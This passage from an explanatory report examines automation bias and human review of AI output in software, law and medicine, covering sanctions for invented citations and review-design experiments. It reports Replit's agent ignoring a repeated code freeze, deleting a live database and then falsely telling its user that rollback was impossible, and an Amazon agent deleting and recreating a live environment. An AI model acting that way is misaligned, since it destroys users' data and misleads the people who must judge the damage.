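The company kept up partly by adding human review, but mostly by shifting review to AI tools. Careful human review still slowed down. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all pull requests fell in 2026, but only because a smaller share of them received a written human comment. The company had also begun to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

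It's hard to say how much automation bias contributed to this. Among similar pull requests, colleagues were about as likely to review AI-written code as other code, which suggests that volume mattered more than special trust in AI. The target may also have contributed, because it counted merged work but not reviews, so reading a colleague's code carefully did nothing for a developer's own total. But AI would have strained reviewers even without a target, and He and colleagues could not compare the company with a similar one that had no target.

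### Whether reversals measure quality

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly over the period. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't conclude that quality was maintained.

A failure rate can fall while the number of failures rises. They estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversals. The share of pull requests reversed would fall by about a fifth, but there would be 40% more reversals. Someone who depends on the software will care more about how often it breaks than about how many successful changes the company made in between.

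A reversal also happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of fixing it. Code that is hard to maintain, or has a security hole that nobody has found, will not show up in the count. If fewer people read the code, reversals could even fall because fewer people notice its faults.

Developers often fix a fault without reverting anything, so He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week after merging AI-written code than after merging other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The researchers also could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they looked no further than 14 days after a merge.

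Some faults take much longer to appear. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts Microsoft's initial report on an outage that hit Outlook and Teams in November 2026. A fix released in July contained a bug that locked up servers under a certain kind of load. The fix was in use worldwide for more than three months before the bug caused the outage. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved, but the case still shows that a change can look successful on any measure that stops after two weeks.

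### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using every kind of tool in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, raised commits by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

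Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. Their model treats code and human effort as complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can replace the other, of 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight at some stage, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output is

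*Y* = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *C* is the amount of code arriving and *H* is the human effort available, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. However much code arrives, output can't rise by more than 26% unless people also do more.

The apparent bottleneck at review offers little reassurance, because the figures don't show that people are still reviewing the code. A release can contain any number of commits, so if commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, the average release could contain about twice as many commits as before. The same gap would appear whether reviewers held back weak code or approved everything and released it on the usual schedule. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to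 85%, so most of the extra code was still merged.

Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software companies build for internal use, where an unchecked error may never reach a public store.

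### How often people review AI code elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides field data from 224 organisations with public AI projects on GitHub. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, about the same as in early 2024. For AI pull requests, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower.

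That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. The review rate was below 30% for people the study calls "fleet operators". Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so even then their work was reviewed less than others' work. The AI share is a minimum, because some developers use AI without leaving a trace. The 80% figure includes silent approvals, so it is weak evidence of how closely anyone read the code.

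Surveys suggest that faulty AI code does reach users. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that four in five organisations have had outages because of it. But this figure doesn't show whether AI code fails more often than other code, because a large organisation that releases thousands of changes will eventually have an outage from almost any source.

### The deleted database at Replit

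In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. SaaStr says the deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, and that the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

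Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to alter live data because the app used one database for both development and real use. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Nothing in the system required a person to approve them, so a reviewer had no chance to catch them.

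Lemkin then relied on the agent for information about the damage. It falsely reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a *rollback*, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack, Replit had already documented that rollbacks covered database changes. Reading the documentation would have been an independent check, whereas asking the agent was much like Schwartz asking ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

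Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit now gives each published app its own production database, which protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching. The company also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss an app without changing it. SaaStr still considered it impossible to enforce a true code freeze on such services.

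### Amazon's outages and a disputed sign-off rule

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, and a tool customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours.

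Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says that a person or any other tool could have caused the same failure. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* adds that the agent inherited those permissions, so the usual approval by several people did not take place. Amazon is right to blame the permissions, but an agent can act on excessive permissions before anyone has considered what it will do.

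The damage stayed small because AWS runs its services separately in different parts of the world. Amazon says the failure affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems, whether or not AI is used.

The better-known sign-off rule is harder to confirm. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting about recent failures. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and in it senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

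Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that before the meeting someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon may have proposed the rule and then dropped or softened it. Treadwell also wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

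In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was an ordinary commission error. Amazon nevertheless describes the cause as unrelated to AI, on the grounds that its systems let one mistake spread too far. Both explanations can be true, since the engineer could have checked the advice and the systems could have contained the mistake.

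A senior sign-off rule might not have caught this error. It would have applied only if the engineer had recognised that acting on a tool's advice made the change "AI-assisted". Where AI writes most of the code, the rule would also cover nearly every change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by the end of the study. A senior engineer there who had to approve the AI-written work of four junior colleagues with average output would review about 160 pull requests a month. At 15 minutes each, that would take 40 hours, or about a quarter of the engineer's working time. A senior engineer who also had an output target would be tempted to approve many of them unread.

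Amazon's top security engineer thinks this kind of approval breaks down when people have to do it over and over. "Humans are not terribly consistent," the engineer said (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

Amazon was meanwhile pressing its staff to use AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports a goal of 80% weekly use, which managers tracked closely. One engineer told The Guardian that management's message was that "speed is the number one priority". Engineers therefore had a reason to use the tools, because their use was measured, while checking the output carefully may have earned them no credit. This does not show that the targets caused the outages.

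Amazon has since revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. The accompanying memo, quoted by Neely (2026) in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, tells engineers that if their work does not benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing". But the memo also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools, so engineers who read it may still think it safer to use them.

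### What a company can undo

Tests make errors less likely to reach users, and releasing changes gradually and being able to reverse them reduce the loss from errors that do. A company with all three can therefore justify less human review than a hospital can. Skipping review of a change to a button's colour may be sensible if a test covers the page and an engineer can restore the old version in a minute.

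Gradual release works best for common faults. Suppose an app handles a million sessions a day and engineers first give a new version to 1% of them. A fault that breaks one session in a hundred will cause about 100 failures on the first day, which the engineers should notice. A fault that breaks one session in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of causing no failures that day. If it causes none, the engineers will release the version to everyone, and the fault will then cause about ten failures a day. Tests can also miss rare faults because, unlike a machine-checked proof, they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed defects that the tests had not caught.

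Rolling back faulty code also does not undo everything the code did. Restoring the previous version of Lemkin's app would not have recovered the deleted records without a database backup. Amazon could repair its checkout, but a shopper who needed something that afternoon may have bought it elsewhere. If faulty code exposes customers' private data, a rollback will not remove the copies other people have made.

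Lawyers, clinicians and print publishers have fewer of these safeguards. A lawyer can't test a brief on a small group of judges before filing it, and withdrawing it doesn't restore the hours other people spent on it. In *Withers*, both clients also lost their lawyers and their trial date. A clinic can correct a wrong message, but the patient may already have acted on it. The Chicago Sun-Times could correct its reading list online but not in the copies it had already printed.

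People also notice errors later in these fields. A broken checkout page produces complaints and alarms within minutes, while an invented allergy may sit in a patient's record until another doctor relies on it. A hospital can limit the harm from a bad AI scribe by introducing it in one clinic first, but each note is about a single patient, and nobody can try it out on someone else beforehand.

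## Policies, training and penalties

After Replit's AI agent deleted SaaStr's data, the company changed its service so that an agent that ignored instructions could do less damage. Most organisations that release bad AI output instead tell people to check it, by writing a policy, running a course or asking for a signature. Courts punish lawyers who still file invented cases. These measures work only if people remember to check and choose to, usually when they are busy and have no particular reason to doubt the draft.

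### A firm that had warned its lawyers

In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* ruling, the American law firm Butler Snow emailed all its lawyers that AI output could look well researched and still be wholly inaccurate. Anyone who wanted to use a chatbot for legal research needed written permission from the head of their practice group and had to check the results by traditional methods. Several of the firm's lawyers published articles about the danger.

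In May 2025, while defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit, the firm filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco described how the citations got past three lawyers. William Cranford wrote the drafts. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added them without looking any of them up, although he knew the policy. Cranford then checked Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors, because he did not normally check citations a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, who headed the practice group, never read the first motion. He scanned the facts and headings of the second and approved it within about 15 minutes.

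Four of the five false citations stood together in one paragraph, so looking up any one of them would have exposed the problem.

Lunsford told the court that he had never received a request to use ChatGPT. The permission rule had been in place for almost two years by then. People in his group may not have wanted to use ChatGPT, or they may have used it without asking, and a manager who only waits for requests cannot tell which.

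The policy also applied only to people who knew they were using AI. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used it, so a warning about chatbots gave them no reason to look up his citations. The firm lacked a clear rule that whoever signs a filing must check every citation in it, including those from a more senior lawyer. Its general counsel acknowledged at the hearing that it needed to make this clear.

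Lunsford said that in more than a decade he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Manasco gave this little weight because Lunsford had no procedure for detecting unvalidated citations. Still, his trust had some basis. Lawyers from another firm later checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the group's filings and found no other invented ones. According to Lunsford, supervisors usually copied citations from earlier briefs, so trusting their citations was fairly safe until one supervisor started getting them from somewhere else.

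Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. She released Butler Snow without sanction because the firm had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct. Her decision is fair to a firm that tried, but it also gives firms a reason to write a policy whether or not anyone follows it. Sullivan & Cromwell's stricter rules, which included mandatory training, did not prevent a similar failure in 2026.

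### What an English court asked of managers

A month before Manasco's ruling, the High Court in London had put more responsibility on the people who run firms. *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations in that case, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

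The court listed guidance that regulators, the Bar Council and the judiciary had issued since 2023, and concluded that guidance alone was not enough. It called on managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take "practical and effective measures" to make lawyers comply, and said judges in future cases would ask whether they had. Under this test, a firm with a good policy that its lawyers ignored might do worse than Butler Snow did in Alabama.

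Despite the wide publicity *Ayinde* received, the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber reported a "considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025 (*UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). One firm had filed fictitious authorities less than three weeks after *Ayinde*. Its compliance officer told the tribunal that his staff had no means of using AI, although they had access to Google.

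A ban on AI does little to stop people from using it without realising. An adviser in another case first denied "unequivocally" that he had used a language model to draft his grounds of appeal, but later decided that he had probably clicked on Google's AI Mode by accident. He had cited a case that does not exist. When the judges asked Google's AI about that case, it named the judges who had supposedly decided it. It gave different names when they reworded the question.

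### Signing for the citations

The Upper Tribunal changed its judicial review claim form, which now requires lawyers to sign a statement that every authority they cite exists, can be found at the citation given and supports the point. A lawyer who signs falsely should expect a referral to their regulator. Both cases in the ruling began before the change, so they do not show whether it works.

Several American states have taken a similar approach. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida amended its rules (docket SC2026-0673) so that anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. According to NY Daily Record (2026), New York's new Part 161 requires people who use AI to understand its limits and keep fictitious authorities out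 of their submissions.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would add a comment to an existing rule, clarifying that the duty of candour to a court includes verifying cited authorities. Another proposed change would make clear that managers should set internal policies on AI, according to ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI specific changes to ethics rules*. Butler Snow already had an internal AI policy.

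Some rules also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The signer of a local form published by Texas Courts lists the programs used and swears that the filing contains no misstated law.

| Rule or proposal | What the filer must ensure | Covers a real case that doesn't support the point? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Tribunal claim form | Each authority exists, can be found and supports the point | Yes |
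| Florida | Authorities exist and are "accurately cited" | Unclear |
| New York | Submissions are accurate and cite no fictitious authority | Probably |
| California (proposed) | No authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context | Yes |
| Texas local form | No misstated law, misrepresented holdings or improper citations | Yes |

The last column matters because citing a real authority that does not support the point is a common fault in the known cases, and confirming that the authority exists will not reveal it.

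Disclosing AI use could help judges decide which briefs to check first. Joe Patrice, an editor at Above the Law, expects disclosure to become useless as AI spreads into all the software lawyers use. Every brief would then carry the same label, he told NPR in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, published by Michigan Public. The adviser who clicked on AI Mode by accident could not have filled in a disclosure form correctly. Florida's Supreme Court has barred the state's lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification rules, which had become a patchwork. The Caribbean Court of Justice requires disclosure only when a judge asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

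Critics also object that lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. When the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text, an article in The Texas Lawbook called the requirement largely redundant and warned of side disputes about compliance. None of the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* thought they were allowed to file invented cases.

But existing rules had gaps. Manasco found that the main federal rule on false filings did not apply to the two motions, because it excludes disputes over the exchange of evidence. Alabama's rule on candour forbids only *knowing* false statements, and nobody had known that the citations were false. She therefore had to use the court's inherent power, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. Florida's new wording avoids this difficulty because signers vouch without qualification that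 the cited cases exist, although they vouch for a filing's "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge. Such rules most clearly help by making careless filings easier to punish. It is less clear whether they also make people check.

### Rising fines and rising counts

Manasco thought that fines had failed. She reasoned that if fines and bad publicity deterred lawyers, she would not have had "so many cases to cite". The fines she listed from earlier cases ranged from $500 to $5,000, although one court had also ordered two firms to pay $31,100 in their opponents' fees and costs.

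Penalties have since grown. In March 2026, a federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which Michigan Public describes as a possible record. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that another court fined lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' legal fees. A judge in Manasco's district suspended a lawyer for three months.

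The number of cases grew too. Charlotin's database held 234 cases when Manasco ruled, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026. UIC Law Library counts 367 US federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, about 2.4 times the 2025 quarterly average.

This does not prove that penalties fail, because the number of known cases also depends on how much lawyers use AI and how often courts detect the errors. Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings rose by 60% and courts became 50% better at spotting invented cases. The count would rise by 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 times even if lawyers were as careless as before. If AI use or detection grew faster than that and the count still rose 2.4 times, lawyers would have become more careful. Some of the rulings from early 2026 also concern filings that predate the larger penalties.

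UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% of the 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026 involved people representing themselves. These people can also face penalties, but many have no law licence to lose, and they are less likely than lawyers to hear about sanctions such as an Alabama judge's reprimand of three attorneys.

People without a lawyer offer a rough comparison group. If penalties had made lawyers much more careful, lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. Lawyers accounted for 42% of US cases (114 of 274) in Pfefferkorn's count from October 2025, and for about 40% in June 2026. This small change is weak evidence against a large deterrent effect. But AI use may have grown faster among lawyers than among people without one, which would hide any improvement.

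Larger fines may also do little, because few of these lawyers appear to have weighed the risk of a fine against the time it takes to check. Suppose a 30-citation brief has an error rate of 0.5% per citation, which gives it a 14% chance of containing at least one fake. If the lawyer has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $5,000, skipping the check costs 0.14 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $210 on average. Checking that the cases exist takes about 15 minutes, or $75 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. (The chance of being caught and the hourly rate are invented.) A lawyer who compared these amounts would already do the check. Cranford and Lunsford apparently never considered it, and a fine ten times as large would do little to change the behavior of someone who does not think there is anything to check.

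Penalties might be more effective if they applied to firms, because a firm's managers can require in advance that all work be checked before release. Courts are inconsistent about penalizing firms. Manasco released Butler Snow, and another firm avoided sanctions when a bankruptcy judge in Alabama reprimanded its former lawyer in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. In the case that led to the three-month suspension, the judge also removed the lawyer's firm from the case.

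### A comparison that could settle it

To find out whether penalties work, researchers would need to know how many filings contain invented cases, including those that nobody caught. They could check every citation in random samples of briefs from before and after some courts introduced tougher penalties, and do the same for similar courts that did not. If invented cases declined more in the courts with tougher penalties, deterrence would be a good explanation.

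If 1% of briefs contained an invented case and tougher penalties halved that rate, the researchers would need about 11,000 briefs in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software could look up most of the cited cases.

Researchers could study certification in the same way in Florida. Before the statewide rule took effect on June 15, 2026, some of the state's judicial circuits required lawyers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, and others did not. Researchers could still sample filings from that period. Better still, a court could randomly choose which lawyers receive a notice that it will look up every citation, which would rule out the possibility that results differed only because stricter courts had different lawyers.

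### Trained physicians who followed wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial did not test the training itself.

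Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning.

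The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases on which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed group must have chosen the right diagnosis about 62% of the time on the other three, compared with about 90% for the error-free group. The wrong advice therefore reduced accuracy considerably but did not mislead the physicians every time.

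Qazi and colleagues conclude that even AI-trained physicians are prone to automation bias, and their trial does show that a 20-hour course did not eliminate it. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Nobody worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of helpful advice. A trial of the training would randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups some wrong recommendations. The same team has since tested a nudge.

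The trial was also small, and half of the advice the flawed group received was wrong. Physicians might catch a smaller share of errors from a tool that rarely makes them.

### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

The information people receive may matter more than whether they have had training. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system that showed its recommendations on a dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others were also told that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues expected both messages to make people think more carefully.

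Only the message about errors led participants to check the system's recommendations more intensively; the reminder of their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and more capable or more motivated participants may have done both. Those warned about errors also rated their own decisions more highly, which is not evidence that the decisions were better.

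Skitka's flight simulation produced a similar pattern. Ordering students to verify did not help, but teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors. Information about errors gives people a reason to expect a mistake and some idea of where to look, which a reminder that mistakes will be their fault does not.

This counts against certificates and policies, which mostly tell people that they are responsible. But being told this in an experiment is a weak form of responsibility, because Kupfer and colleagues' participants were not going to lose a licence over a bad choice, whereas a lawyer who signs the Upper Tribunal's form might. Information about errors has limits too. Butler Snow had told Reeves by email how convincing false output could look, but two years later he used ChatGPT's citations without checking them. A warning may need to come closer to the moment of release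 and specify which errors to expect.

### The case for rules that people sometimes ignore

The best argument for these measures is that most of them take very little time. An email or an extra line on a form takes minutes, so it is worthwhile if it prevents even an occasional bad filing. Training can take much longer. Each physician in Qazi and colleagues' study spent 20 hours on the course, enough time for a lawyer to do 80 lookups of 15 minutes each. A short course on the errors a tool actually makes might be a better use of time.

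Rules also settle in advance who is responsible. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the drafter, the partner and the head of the group each assumed that somebody else had checked the citations or would do so. A rule that the signer answers for every citation removes that excuse and makes it easier for opponents to recover what they spent exposing a fake one.

The known cases include only failures. No database records the lawyer who reads about *Johnson v. Dunn*, looks up a citation and deletes it, or the firm whose policy persuades most of its lawyers to check. The known cases would therefore look much the same whether policies stopped 10% of bad filings or 90%.

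Policies are likely to work better when they require a specific step. After the false citations came to light, Butler Snow told the court that it would adopt a procedure for confirming that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant before filing. Unlike the old policy, this procedure applies to citations from any source, so it would have covered Cranford, who did not know that ChatGPT was involved.

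## Review designs that make people judge before they accept

Butler Snow's new procedure for confirming citations still depends on a busy lawyer following it. A company can instead build the check into the screen where the reviewer sees the AI's output. The screen might withhold the output until the reviewer has thought about the problem, or show the evidence next to each claim.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

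Cognitive forcing began in fields such as medicine, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it for AI advice. Their 199 participants identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements but missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

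The researchers tested three forcing designs. Some people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then revise it. Some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other people either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or worked without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time, so wrong advice still did a lot of harm. The three designs did not differ reliably.

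Across all the meals, forcing made no real difference: people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals it got right from about 72% to 67%. People probably rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

Whether forcing helps overall therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. With an AI that was right half the time, it would raise their accuracy from about 40% to 47%. These figures are rough because the five-point loss on good advice could be due to chance.

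Buçinca and colleagues also report that people handled wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation, and it makes the evidence that people disliked forcing designs look stronger than it is. On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People found the forcing designs more complex, however. Dislike of forcing was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thinking, who also benefited most from it.

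### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

An explanation meant as a gentler way to make people think can simply make an answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers were tempting.

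| What people saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and source links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and source links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this happens when checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, because people then have little reason to check. In terms of the earlier inequality, an explanation helps only if it reduces *T*, the time a check takes.

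In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance in a large maze (50 squares by 50), but not in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. Writing the same path out as "left, left, up, right" did not help, because following the written directions took a lot of effort. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

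Medical reasoning is harder to check than a highlighted path, because anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

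The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, beating those without AI by 12.2 percentage points and those who saw only a diagnosis by 7.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with only a diagnosis. With the list, they chose its wrong first entry 63% to 80% of the time. A list of alternatives may look complete and discourage people from thinking of others.

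Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. The reasoning may have persuaded radiologists to accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice.

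### Confidence signals

A tool can also display a confidence level for its output. Qazi and colleagues developed a nudge for physicians that combines the model's baseline accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals. Reviewers can use the baseline to estimate how many errors to expect, and the colours as a guide to where those errors might be.

Colours help only if errors are concentrated in the outputs they mark. Suppose a tool makes errors in ten of 100 drafts and marks 20 as uncertain, including six of the ten bad ones. A marked draft then has a 30% chance of containing an error, and an unmarked one has a 5% chance. A reviewer with time for only 20 drafts should check the marked ones. But a reviewer who treats the other 80 as safe will release four drafts with errors, and each is an omission error caused by the signal.

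Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested colour-coding without a baseline figure. About 400 people answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answers, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw red or pink highlighting on words in the advice to which the model had assigned a low probability.

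On the logic questions, highlighting made people better at resisting wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Highlighting did not improve the overall balance between the two on either task. One difficulty is that a model's uncertainty about a word is different from uncertainty about a fact. It may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities, then give a false number a high one. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from showing the AI's confidence as a percentage.

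On the logic questions, a plain reminder to verify the advice worked better than highlighting. It made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice, though it did not improve this balance for the jars. Skitka's students did no better when they saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Bo and colleagues showed each participant only four pieces of advice, and they warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

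### Questions about assumptions and planted errors

Another approach is to ask the reviewer a question about the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers had planted one mistake, such as a missing step, in each of three plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered neither.

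People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the group without questions. But participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so an organisation that chose a design by asking its staff might choose the wrong one.

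An employer could also plant errors, a form of the reliance drills that Bengio and colleagues mention. The share that reviewers catch would estimate *d*, the chance that a check finds an error. Without such a test, an employer learns about *d* only when something goes wrong. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

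Planting errors might also improve checking. If five of 1,000 drafts contain real errors, adding errors to 20 more gives the reviewer five times as many to find. The employer can immediately tell the reviewer about any planted errors they missed, and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers. But the writing experiment used planted errors only to measure people's performance, so it does not show that planting errors makes reviewers more careful.

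The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones, because a reviewer who catches every invented court case may still miss real cases that do not support the argument. The employer must also remove any planted error the reviewer misses. In a hospital, it would be safer to plant errors only in copies that cannot reach a patient's record.

### Thirty seconds per draft

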